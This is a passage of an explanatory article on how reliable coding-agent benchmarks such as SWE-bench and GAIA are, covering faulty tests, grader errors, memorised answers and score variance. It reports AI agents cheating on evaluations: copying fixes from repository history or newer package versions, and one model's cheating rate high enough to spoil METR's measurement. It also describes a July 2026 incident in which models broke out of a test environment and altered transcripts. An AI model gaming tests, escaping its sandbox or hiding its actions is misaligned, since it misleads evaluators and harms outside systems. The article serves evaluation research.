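The scores in different rows aren't directly comparable. GPT-4o scored 16% on the full set and 33.2% on Verified, with no change to the model. OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the filtering removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. The first row also involves no agent, so part of the later rise comes from letting models search, edit and run code in a loop.

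The rise to 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro may also partly reflect more generous spending, since GPT-5 scored 25.9% under the $2 limit but 41.8% in Deng and colleagues' main results. Public tasks may be easier than private ones. Under the tighter limits, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public part and 17.8% on the commercial part, where it had the best score of any model.

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to stop too. It had found faulty tests among the tasks models failed most often, and signs that models had memorized some of the answers. It recommended the public part of SWE-bench Pro instead. In July it withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, having judged about 30% of the public Pro tasks to be broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding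 test is broken* notes that OpenAI didn't name a replacement.

Other developers continued to report SWE-bench scores. Anthropic reported Verified, Pro and Multilingual scores for Claude Opus 4.5, and its February 2026 report on Opus 4.6 covered Verified and Multilingual. In June, it published Verified and Pro scores for Mythos 5 and its more restricted counterpart, Fable 5. Anthropic's comparison table for Opus 4.8, as copied in jc-aiwiki's *Claude Opus 4.8*, has Verified and Pro scores for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro but only a Pro score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In August 2026, *Intern-S2-Preview* still reported Pro and Multilingual scores.

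Organisations that run the tests themselves have also made different choices about Pro. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, replaced Pro with another benchmark, DeepSWE, in June 2026 after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, runs Pro with its own set-up and tracks the results on a public dashboard, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes.

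## Grading errors: correct work rejected and faulty work accepted

An automatic grader can reject correct work, which lowers the score, or accept faulty work, which raises it. Suppose an agent does a share *p* of the tasks correctly. If the grader rejects a share *r* of its correct work and accepts a share *a* of its faulty work, the expected score is

score = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

If a grader rejects 10% of correct work (*r*) and accepts 20% of faulty work (*a*), an agent that does 60% of the tasks correctly scores 62%. The score is close to the true rate because the two errors nearly cancel, but the grader has misjudged 14% of the tasks. Under the same grader, an agent that does 20% of the tasks correctly scores 34%, and one that does 90% correctly scores 83%, so the gap between them shrinks from 70 points to 49. *r* and *a* can also differ from one agent to another, which can put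 agents in the wrong order.

### Correct patches that fail the tests

For its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI chose 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82, had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable person or model. The tests for 35.5% of the 138 tasks required one particular way of writing the fix, and the tests for 18.8% checked for things the task description didn't ask for. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other faults.

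The test for the task pylint-4551 is too narrow. Pylint checks Python code, and its pyreverse tool draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which are labels that show what kind of value a variable holds. If the code said `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`. The programmer who made the change put part of it in a new function named `get_annotation`.

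The issue never mentions that name, but the hidden test file imports it. If an agent writes the same logic under another name, or builds it into an existing function, Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in the file. The task then scores zero, even if the diagrams are exactly what the user asked for. To pass, an agent has to guess the name or already know it. A reviewer agent doesn't solve this, because it reads the same issue and can't tell that the name matters.

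The tests for the task sympy-18199 check for fixes that the task does not request. The task concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function that solves equations of the form *x*<sup>*n*</sup> = *a* mod *p*. According to the issue, the function misses the root *x* = 0 when *a* is divisible by *p*. The original pull request fixed that problem and two others, and its tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often made the requested fix but failed the tests for the other two problems.

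The 59.4% figure applies to the 138 audited tasks, not to all 500. Faulty tests make a task hard to pass, so a sample of tasks that o3 often failed will contain unusually many of them. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, note that estimating the rate for the whole benchmark would require a representative sample. The audit does imply a minimum of 82 out of 500 tasks, or 16.4%, which would be the share if none of the other 362 tasks had such a flaw.

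An agent may be able to score honestly above 83.6%, the share of tasks that OpenAI had not found flawed. Claude Mythos 5's reported score of 95.5% corresponds to about 478 of the 500 tasks. Even if it passed all 418 tasks not found flawed, it must also have passed about 60 of the 82 flawed ones. Perhaps the engineers were too pessimistic about some of these, or the model guessed what the tests required. It may also have seen the answers in training, as OpenAI suspects of several earlier models.

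### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro was supposed to prevent such failures by listing the requirements and naming the functions that its tests call, but in July 2026 OpenAI reported that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automatic filter first examined each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed twice. In one review, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public set). In the other, five engineers judged each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, so the audit could have missed broken tasks among them.

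A "broken" task may reject correct work because its tests are too strict or its description is misleading or omits a requirement. It may also accept an incomplete fix because its tests check too little. Checking too little was the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the public tasks, whereas the agent review assigned it to 4.1%. A correct fix can still pass such tests, so a 30% share of broken tasks doesn't limit honest scores to 70%.

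Outsiders can check the audit only in part. Anyone can inspect the public tasks, but OpenAI's announcement mentions no release of its verdicts on individual tasks, so other reviewers can compare only totals. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%, based on a separate audit. Without the tasks that have weak tests, OpenAI's two figures fall to about 23% and 25%, close to the top of that range. This agreement matters because OpenAI has an interest in the result, as faulty tests are a convenient explanation for a model's failures. Only Scale AI can audit the held-out and commercial parts of Pro.

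### Faulty patches that pass the tests

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break something that another file tests and still pass. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, measured how often this happens. They took 877 patches from three agents, all of which had passed on SWE-bench Verified, and ran every available test file on them. Of these patches, 68 (7.8%) failed tests that the reference patch passed. The agents' resolve rates fell by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points, but their ranking stayed the same.

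Wang and colleagues also looked for faults that none of the developers' tests would catch. Their tool, PatchDiff, gives a language model the agent's patch and the reference patch and prompts it to write a test that one passes and the other fails. PatchDiff then runs each test 20 times on each patch and discards tests with inconsistent results. It found that 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the reference patches.

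One of the faulty patches accepted was for sympy-22714. In SymPy, creating a point with evaluation switched off crashed with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", even when the coordinates were ordinary numbers. The reference patch corrects the check for imaginary numbers, while the agent's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off. Both stop the crash and pass the benchmark's tests, but the agent's patch now lets users create a point with an imaginary coordinate.

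A patch that behaves differently from the reference patch isn't always wrong, because the issue may allow either behaviour. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. From this they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates resolve rates by about six percentage points. The estimate counts every undecided patch as correct; if all of them were wrong, the share would be about 31%. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier manual check of 251 patches written by SWE-agent, an early coding agent, running on GPT-4, which found that 12.75% were wrong but had passed.

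In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write additional tests and reviewed by hand any case where an agent's patch and the reference patch behaved differently. One task, from the Python charting library seaborn, asks for a curve-fitting function to handle missing data in either of two inputs, *x* and *y*. The original test has missing values in both. An IBM agent's patch passed it but gave an error when only *x* had missing values. Yu, Zhu and colleagues found 26 tasks in Verified with inadequate tests that OpenAI's human reviewers had missed.

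They also found faults in the program that reads SWE-bench's test results. The program extracts the name and outcome of each test from a text log, and it could misread entries that ran over more than one line. In one Django task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Fixing the program changed the list of required tests for 271 of the 500 Verified tasks, and 79 patches that had passed now failed.

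With both the new tests and the repaired program, 169 patches on Verified and 176 on Lite that had previously passed now failed. Ranks changed for 11 of 45 entries on Verified and 18 of 44 on Lite. Amazon's coding agent had led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of an agent called devlo with 54.2%, but both scored 53.6% after the corrections.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later project, produced much larger changes. It first generated tests for code that was related to each reference patch but that existing tests didn't reach. It then had a model write deliberately wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and added tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on Verified. All 30 agents changed rank. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it fifth, and the second-placed agent took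 the lead with 65.4%.

The new tests might be rejecting some good patches. As Wu and colleagues point out, adding required tests to a fixed set of patches can only lower the number of passes or leave it unchanged, so a lower score doesn't show that the new tests are right. The SWE-ABS team checked its tests for all 500 tasks and found that the tests for 53 of them depended on details of the reference patch. It corrected those tests before calculating the figures above. Leaving out the 53 tasks would reduce the rejections to 1,683, or 15.2%.

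Some of the remaining tests are also debatable. In the paper's main example, a Django issue is a request to pass a database password to another program in a new way. The reference patch converts the password to text first. 25 agents' patches don't, so they fail the new test, which uses a password that isn't text, such as a whole number. A careful programmer might well have allowed for such passwords, but the issue, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention them. By OpenAI's standard, the test could count as too wide.

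The number of faulty patches a study finds also depends heavily on its tests. The tests from *UTBoost* reject only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, about 1%. The problem persists on harder tasks. *SWE-ABS* also covers 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the stronger tests reduced agents' scores by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on Verified.

### What maintainers would merge

Project maintainers can judge a patch without relying on tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written patches. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, all run with the same scaffold. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch.

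The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the human-written reference patches and accepted only 68% of them, even though the projects had merged them all. METR used this rate to adjust for how strict and inconsistent reviewers can be. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, for example, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. After this adjustment, the automatic grader's scores were still 24.2 percentage points higher on average than the maintainers'. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

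Not all of these rejections are grading errors in the sense used so far. The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, so the tests had accepted faulty work. Other patches worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. SWE-bench wasn't designed to grade style, so these patches make the score misleading only if readers use it to predict how much usable code an agent will produce.

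The choice of judge can change which model looks better. METR converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5 had a longer horizon than Claude Opus 4 under the automatic grader (39 minutes against 35) but a shorter one under the maintainers' decisions (2 minutes against 4). METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. It also warns that horizons calculated from SWE-bench are unstable because most of the tasks are similar in length.

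The agents had one attempt and couldn't revise their patches in response to reviews, whereas human contributors usually revise theirs. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write patches that maintainers would accept, and it thinks better prompting might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better.

METR also tested for the opposite error by showing maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. Maintainers would have merged a failed patch on only one of those issues. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that most of the tasks it audited had faulty tests, but METR's sample was small and not random, and the two organisations asked different questions. OpenAI's engineers assessed whether a task's tests could reject a working patch, while METR's maintainers decided whether they would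 merge a particular patch and could turn down a working one because of its style.

An agent that scores 80% on Verified could have correctly solved anywhere from roughly 64% to 88% of the tasks. Its score represents 400 passes and 100 failures. If 11% to 20% of the passes are faulty, between 320 and 356 are genuine. As many as 82 of the failures could be correct patches rejected by the flawed tests that OpenAI found. METR's check of failed patches suggests that the true share is in the lower part of the range, but these error rates come from different agents and may not apply to a new one.

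### Wrong answers in GAIA

When a stored answer in GAIA is wrong, the grader rejects the correct answer and accepts the wrong one. Users have reported suspected mistakes on the dataset's Hugging Face discussion page, under titles such as "Wrong answers in some tasks". These reports can't establish an error rate, because people tend to report the questions they got wrong.

The most systematic evidence comes from the *GAIA-Verified* audit, which found 27 defective validation questions. On questions like these, a better agent can score lower. Suppose a multi-agent scaffold's searcher finds an outdated figure that matches the stored answer. If its reviewer replaces that figure with the correct current one, the system loses a point. Three accurate agents voting on the answer would lose the point more consistently than one careless agent. Near the top of the leaderboard, where a single question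 can separate two entries, a few such cases could decide the order.

Graders that match text can also reject a correct answer because of its form. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, an article about faults in AI benchmarks, describes a grader that rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00" because the stored answer was "$5". GAIA's scorer would accept "$5.00" but reject "5 dollars", since it removes symbols but not words. An agent that fails in this way has found the right amount but hasn't followed the formatting instructions.

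### Credit gained by cheating

Agents sometimes pass a task by exploiting a weakness in the test instead of doing the work, and whoever reports the score has to decide how to count those passes. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 60, passes 20 by cheating and fails 20. Its score is 60% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. Discarding the 20 cheated attempts gives 60 out of 80, or 75%. This assumes that the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard.

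In June 2026 this choice prevented METR (2026) from getting a usable measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was testing the model on its own set of software tasks to find its time horizon. It detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. R&D World gives the results for each way of counting:

| How METR counted cheated attempts | Time horizon |
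|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 20 because of how METR calculates a time horizon. It fits a curve in which the log-odds of success fall as tasks get longer: log-odds = α − β log *t*, where *t* is the time a person needs. The model's chance of success is 50% when the log-odds are zero, which happens at log *t* = α/β. Extra passes on long tasks flatten the curve, which reduces β and can increase this *t* enormously. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the longest tasks take a person about a day, so a horizon of 270 hours is an extrapolation far beyond anything METR tested. Discarding the cheated attempts avoids counting them as passes or failures, but it removes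 data from some of the most informative tasks, which is why the confidence interval is so wide.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. According to Transformer, METR's usual rule would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. Counting cheating as success would instead imply that GPT-5.6 Sol could do jobs lasting nearly seven working weeks. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although the post includes an unflattering finding about its model.

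GAIA and SWE-bench scores can't change this much, because each is a percentage and every cheated task shifts it by the same small amount. But both benchmarks count a cheated pass as a success unless someone reads the trajectory and removes the pass. Readers can recalculate a score under another rule for cheated passes only if the developer publishes the trajectories.

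## Contamination: scores raised by prior exposure to the answers

A grader can rightly accept a correct patch even though the agent only repeated a fix it had seen before. The score then overstates how well the agent would repair new bugs, which have no published fix to repeat.

### Four kinds of exposure

For the Django task about usernames that end in a stray line break, a model or agent could have seen the answer in four ways.

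Training on Django's source code teaches a model that the rules for usernames are in `validators.py`. Any programmer who has worked on Django for years also has this ordinary knowledge.

Contamination occurs when a model is trained on both the bug report and the pull request, which shows that the fix replaces `$` with `\Z`. This can happen without anyone cheating, because AI companies collect public code and web pages in bulk, including these pages.

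**Training on the benchmark's files.** SWE-bench's data files list each task's ID with its issue text, reference patch and tests. A model trained on them could produce the patch from the ID alone. The score is equally inflated whether a developer included the files on purpose, which is cheating, or a web crawl collected them by accident.

An agent can find the answer during the test, for example by installing a newer version of Django and copying the corrected line. NIST, the US standards agency, counts this as cheating even if no rule forbade it, because the evaluator's intent is what matters for a measurement, whether or not the model understood it. In a real job, checking whether a newer version already fixes the bug would be sensible.

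Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, treat prior access as contamination when it lets a system earn its score by some means other than the claimed ability. By this standard, knowing Django's code is fair if the claim is that an agent can maintain Django, but it inflates the score if the claim is that the agent can repair software it has never seen.

It is hard to train a model on a project's code without also training it on the project's past bug fixes. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that training sets usually contain recent copies of a project, which already include the old fixes. Across six bug-fixing benchmarks, more than 85% of the source projects were in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training, and more than half of the fixes were still in the projects' current code.

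### Comparing older and newer tasks

If models rely on memory, they should do worse on tasks created after their training data ends. Jimenez and colleagues tried a version of this test in 2023, giving each model the files that the human programmer had changed and comparing tasks from before 2023 with later ones. Claude 2 resolved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones, while ChatGPT-3.5 did slightly better on the newer ones (0.77% against 0.49%). GPT-4 resolved 1.96% of the older tasks and none of the newer ones, but they could afford to run it on only a quarter of the tasks. They concluded that models were unlikely to be passing by reproducing a later version of the code. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) lists two later papers that also argued contamination had a limited effect.

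The 2023 result was reasonable evidence about the models of that year, but it doesn't apply to later ones. Those models scored below 5%, so there were few successes that memory could explain. They were also given the right files, so they didn't need to know where to look, which is one of the things memory helps with most. Researchers can no longer repeat the comparison on SWE-bench Verified, because most of its fixes date from before 2023 and nearly all leading models have training data from 2024 or later.

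### OpenAI's recall probe

A more direct test is to ask a model for the answer without letting it see the code. OpenAI did this for its February 2026 review of Verified, after finding that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from Django, require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned this parameter as "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django's release notes list it under version 4.1.

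OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, chosen to exclude reasoning models, about every task in Verified. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, reference patch and tests. It got 15 turns per task and could change its approach after each reply, rewrite the model's instructions and supply the first words of the model's answer. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new task-specific detail the model had revealed, on a scale from "none" to "strong". A second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself in the strong cases, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the published examples by hand.

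All three models could reproduce the fix or the wording of the task for some tasks. OpenAI prints one example from each:

- Gemini 3 Flash, given only the ID of the Django username task, produced the description and the whole reference patch, down to the line numbers.
- GPT-5.2, given part of a sentence about database queries during login, produced the two lines that the fix adds to Django.
- Claude Opus 4.5, told roughly what an issue in the astronomy library Astropy was about, named the file and function and quoted a comment and the code below it word for word.

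Gemini's answer is much stronger evidence of contamination than Opus 4.5's. Opus 4.5 quoted lines that the fix deleted, which the model could have learned from Astropy's earlier public code without seeing the fix. Gemini's answer still doesn't prove training on the benchmark's files, because a SWE-bench ID contains the number of the original pull request, which the model could have seen elsewhere.

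A model can recall the text of a fix and still need to understand the code to apply it correctly. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's answer as the exact reference patch, but the transcript shows the patch's two lines in the wrong place. The reference patch first checks whether the username was passed under another label, such as an email address, and stops the login only if it is still missing. GPT-5.2's version stops the login before that check, which would lock out users who log in by email.

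The probe shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model could recall, or how the models scored on those tasks compared with the rest. A model that can recite a two-line fix might also have been able to work it out without having seen it. If GPT-5.2 passed all 31 near-impossible tasks from memory, they added 6.2 percentage points to its score, which is a rough ceiling for that part of the effect. Memory may also have helped on ordinary tasks, where a pass raises no suspicion.

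Recall probes can also miss contamination. A model may fail to recite a fix that it would still recognise while working on the code.

### What a model knows when it shouldn't

Researchers can also withhold information a task needs and check whether the model supplies it anyway. In one such experiment, cited in *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), models had to name the file containing a bug. They were right up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% of the time on files from outside the benchmark. Even outside the benchmark, a model can often guess the right file from the bug report because project files have descriptive names, so only success beyond that level points to memory.

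Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, revealed each Verified task to a model a piece at a time, starting with the ID and a few fragments of the issue. Human experts judged whether the replies contained details that the model had not yet been given. Every model tested showed clear signs of exposure on more than 65% of tasks and reproduced parts of the patch or the tests on more than 18%. The 18% figure is better evidence because the 65% figure includes correct file and function names, which a model could infer from other training data about the project.

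Other methods check finished patches for near-copies of the reference patches, which should be common if an agent has memorized the answers. Scale Labs found no cluster of near-copies among passing solutions on two parts of *SWE Atlas*, its newer set of coding tests. But a model can remember the idea of a fix and write it differently, and two programmers may independently write the same one-line repair. *Cross-Context Verification* proposes running the same task in separate sessions, on the theory that memorized answers come out the same each time while reasoned ones vary. One-line repairs limit this method too, because they may come out the same each time even when the model has not memorized them.

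### How much of the score is recall?

Two studies from 2026 attempt the estimate that OpenAI's probe could not provide. Wu and colleagues started from the idea that a model has probably seen a fix if its training data included the project and the fix was still in the code when that data was collected. They tested the first condition by giving the model the beginnings of code snippets that recur within one project but are rare elsewhere. If the model completes *k* of *n* snippets exactly, and would complete a share *P*<sub>0</sub> of such snippets from projects it had never seen, the probability of doing at least this well by chance is

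*p* = Σ<sub>*i*=*k*..*n*</sub> C(*n*, *i*) *P*<sub>0</sub><sup>*i*</sup>(1 − *P*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*n*−*i*</sup>

If *P*<sub>0</sub> is 8%, for example, a model would complete about 4 of 50 snippets by chance, and the probability of completing 12 or more is about 1 in 2,000. Every closed model in the study passed this test for SWE-bench's projects. Wu and colleagues then compared each reference patch with the project's code at the model's training cutoff, and set aside the tasks whose fix was still in that code. For most of the top ten entries on Verified as of October 2025, this left 174 of the 500 tasks.

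All ten entries scored lower on the remaining tasks. The best, from TRAE, fell from 78.8% to 74.7%, and the tenth-ranked, the OpenHands scaffold with Claude Sonnet 4, fell from 70.4% to 62.1%. Wu and colleagues express these as relative drops of 5.2% and 11.8%. On tasks that would take a person one to four hours, the relative drops were 20% or more, but at most 25 such tasks remained.

Part of the overall drop comes from the mix of tasks rather than memory. Long tasks make up 14% of the remaining tasks, compared with 8% of the full set. If each entry's success rates on the remaining short and long tasks were weighted by the full set's mix, TRAE would score 77.6% and OpenHands 65.1%. Their losses would then be about one point for TRAE and five for OpenHands, with the other eight entries in between.

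Even these figures could be wrong in either direction. Fixes that programmers later replaced may have been harder to write, which would exaggerate the effect of memory. But a pull request stays on GitHub after the code has changed, so a model may have read the fix for a supposedly clean task, which would understate the effect.

Chen and colleagues kept the tasks and disguised the code. They reworded the issue, renamed the project's files and functions, changed the order of the code and rewrote passages near the fix without changing what they did. An agent working on Django might find a class called `LedgerSuite` where it expected `QuerySet`. They used the same simple scaffold for every model:

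| Model | Original code | Disguised code | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The Gemini figures cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of exposure, so its larger drop is no surprise.

Chen and colleagues checked whether the disguise itself makes tasks harder by applying it to 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports their reading only weakly, because if the disguise had hurt as much as it did on Verified, the model would have solved just four or five fewer tasks, and chance could hide a difference that small.

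Most of the loss came from the new names. Renaming alone lowered the scores of the three models tested on each change by 6 to 7.4 points, whereas rewriting the code near the fix lowered them by 1.2 to 2.8. An agent relying on a memorized patch should do worse after the rewriting as well. The agents also spent over 80% of their extra steps exploring the code, and in one Django task an agent took 217 steps instead of 37 but submitted the same patch. So the study seems to measure mainly how much agents benefit from knowing the project, since a human Django expert would also be slower with the names changed.

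Together, the two studies suggest that memorized fixes added a few points to the scores of 2025's leading agents, and that familiarity with the projects added several more. That isn't enough to explain the rise from 2% to 80%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the benchmark still reflects real progress, since the relative drop shrank from 42.5% for models released in 2023 to 5.2% for those released in 2025. But neighbouring entries on a leaderboard often differ by only a few points.

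The findings are more reassuring for comparisons between scaffolds. Seven of the top ten entries used Claude 4 models, and their relative drops were all between 7% and 12%. Memorized fixes are stored in the model, so they help a single agent and a multi-agent team built on that model to a similar degree.

### Answers found during the test

Whether an agent finds answers during the test depends on the tools the scaffold provides and how the agent uses them. Angulo and colleagues therefore argue that a benchmark's makers can't certify it free of this kind of leak. Whoever reports a score has to check that particular run.

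SWE-bench tasks come with the project's version history, which records every change to the code. The history should stop when the issue was opened. In 2025, users discovered that agents working on SWE-bench Verified could find later changes in it, including the fix. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes the same flaw in SWE-bench Pro, in two other benchmarks of this type and, to a lesser extent, in SWE-bench Multilingual. Leftover files can also contain answers. NIST discovered that agents had found the solution to a cybersecurity task in a configuration file.

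Estimates of how often agents retrieve existing fixes differ widely. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman used AI reviewers to search past test records from CAISI, NIST's centre for AI evaluation. They found that the agent had passed by looking up or installing newer code in 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified records, which they call a lower bound. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro. The model's scores fell sharply when Jain's company, Cursor, sealed the repository history and restricted internet access.

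The two figures describe different models, tasks and test environments, and the first is a share of all runs while the second is a share of successes. Cursor sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in how rival systems look. The model might also have solved some of the tasks behind the 63% figure without looking up the fix. Still, the comparison shows why a low rate in one evaluation is weak evidence of a low rate in another.

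Evaluators can close most of these routes on SWE-bench, because an agent can repair code without the internet. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a set-up with no network access and no repository history from after the issue. But isolation can fail. Angulo and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which models taking a cybersecurity test, with some safeguards deliberately relaxed, broke out of their test environment and into other organisations' systems. Investigators also found that the transcripts had been altered, so reading them would not have been enough to show what had happened.

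### GAIA's answers on the open web

Evaluators can't turn off internet access for GAIA, because most of its questions require it. Mialon and colleagues expected some protection from their rule against answers that already appeared in plain text online, but the rule stopped protecting the validation set once they published its answers. Hugging Face asks people not to repost the answers or train on them, but it can't enforce this. Researchers and companies, such as NEAR AI, distribute their own packaged copies of the set. An agent that searches for a distinctive phrase from a validation question may therefore find the answer instead of the sources needed to work it out.

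There is no published estimate of how much contamination raises GAIA scores. The nearest evidence comes from *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested web-browsing agents on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, an older set that many exam-preparation sites have copied, the main agent came across the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions, and it got more than 95% of those right. Another agent, Gemini Deep Research, opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from a similar set.

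Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4% on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a newer and harder set. The agent scored 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on those where its searches turned up no site associated with benchmarks. But it came across the answer to only three of the 149, so copied answers could have added two points at most. The rest of the gap may only reflect a difference in difficulty between the two groups of questions. NIST also mentions that blocking Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, lowered models' performance in a Scale AI study by about 15%, but it doesn't specify which questions that figure covers.

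A multi-agent scaffold may be more exposed to this problem. If five sub-agents search in parallel, any one of them may come across a copy of the answers. That sub-agent then passes the lead agent a short result, so a reader who checks only the lead agent's record will not see where the answer came from.

The test set is safer because its answers are private, but its questions are public, so anyone can work out the answers and post them where later agents may find them. A developer can also use the leaderboard to check whether a changed answer is right, by submitting twice with only that answer different and comparing the scores. None of this proves that the entries above 90% used leaked answers. Mialon and colleagues listed the ability to check an agent's reasoning as one of GAIA's safeguards, but Hugging Face lets developers submit answers without a trajectory.

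### Newer, private and licensed tasks

The most direct remedy for memorized answers is to replace old tasks with new ones. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench both keep adding tasks from recent issues, so evaluators can choose tasks that a model cannot have seen in training. The 110 newer tasks in Chen and colleagues' check came from SWE-rebench's March 2026 set. GPT-5.4-mini scored about 30 points lower on them than on Verified, but most of that gap is probably because the newer tasks are harder, since disguising the code on Verified lowered the model's score by only 11 points.

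New tasks also do not stay new for long. A set of tasks from March is new for a model trained in January but not for one trained in the autumn. Scores from different months come from different tasks. Chen and colleagues add that these sets are small and cover a limited range of problems. An agent can still look up a fix that is already on GitHub, however recent the task is.

Private tasks avoid that problem if the underlying code is also private, as it is in the commercial part of SWE-bench Pro. Comparing public and private scores can reveal contamination, but only if the two sets are equally hard. Claude Opus 4.1 scored five points lower on Pro's commercial part than on its public part, which could mean that it had seen some of the public code or that the startups' code was harder. The same doubt applies to the gaps between GAIA's validation and test scores. Angulo and colleagues warn that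 withholding a test set protects only the questions and answers. A model may still have read the public documents behind them or practised on many questions of the same pattern.

The evidence is mixed on whether licences meant to deter training, such as the copyleft ones behind SWE-bench Pro's public tasks, prevent contamination. OpenAI's recall probe found fewer and milder cases of contamination on Pro than on Verified, and no model produced a complete reference patch. The licences may have helped, but Pro's patches are also much longer, and a model is less likely to recite a hundred lines than two. According to Scale Labs, Anthropic screened Pro, Verified and Multilingual for signs of memorization and excluded the tasks it flagged before reporting scores for Claude Opus 4.7. A licence also does not stop an agent from reading the fix during a test, as Cursor's results on Pro show.

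*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) addresses that second problem. Its developers repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks and introduced a locked test procedure that applies every patch to a clean copy of the environment. They acknowledge that these changes prevent agents from retrieving answers but don't rule out memorization, since the answers are older than the models. Leading systems solve almost every task in the new version.

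Mialon and colleagues recommended removing broken questions from GAIA and adding new ones every year, but its leaderboard was still using the original test set in the summer of 2026. Publishing trajectories would at least let outsiders look for copied answers. SWE-bench already keeps trajectories for leaderboard entries, which NIST notes let users assess the effect of the version-history leak after they discovered it.

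## Sampling error and run-to-run variance

A benchmark score depends partly on chance, even with a perfect grader and tasks that no model has seen before. The benchmark's makers could have picked other tasks of the same kind, which the agent might have found easier or harder. The agent might also have scored differently on the same tasks, because it rarely works through a task the same way twice.

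### The margin around a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger imaginary collection. The quantity of interest is *p*, the share of the whole collection that the agent would pass. If the agent attempts each of *n* independent tasks once, the standard error, which is the typical distance between its score and *p*, is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

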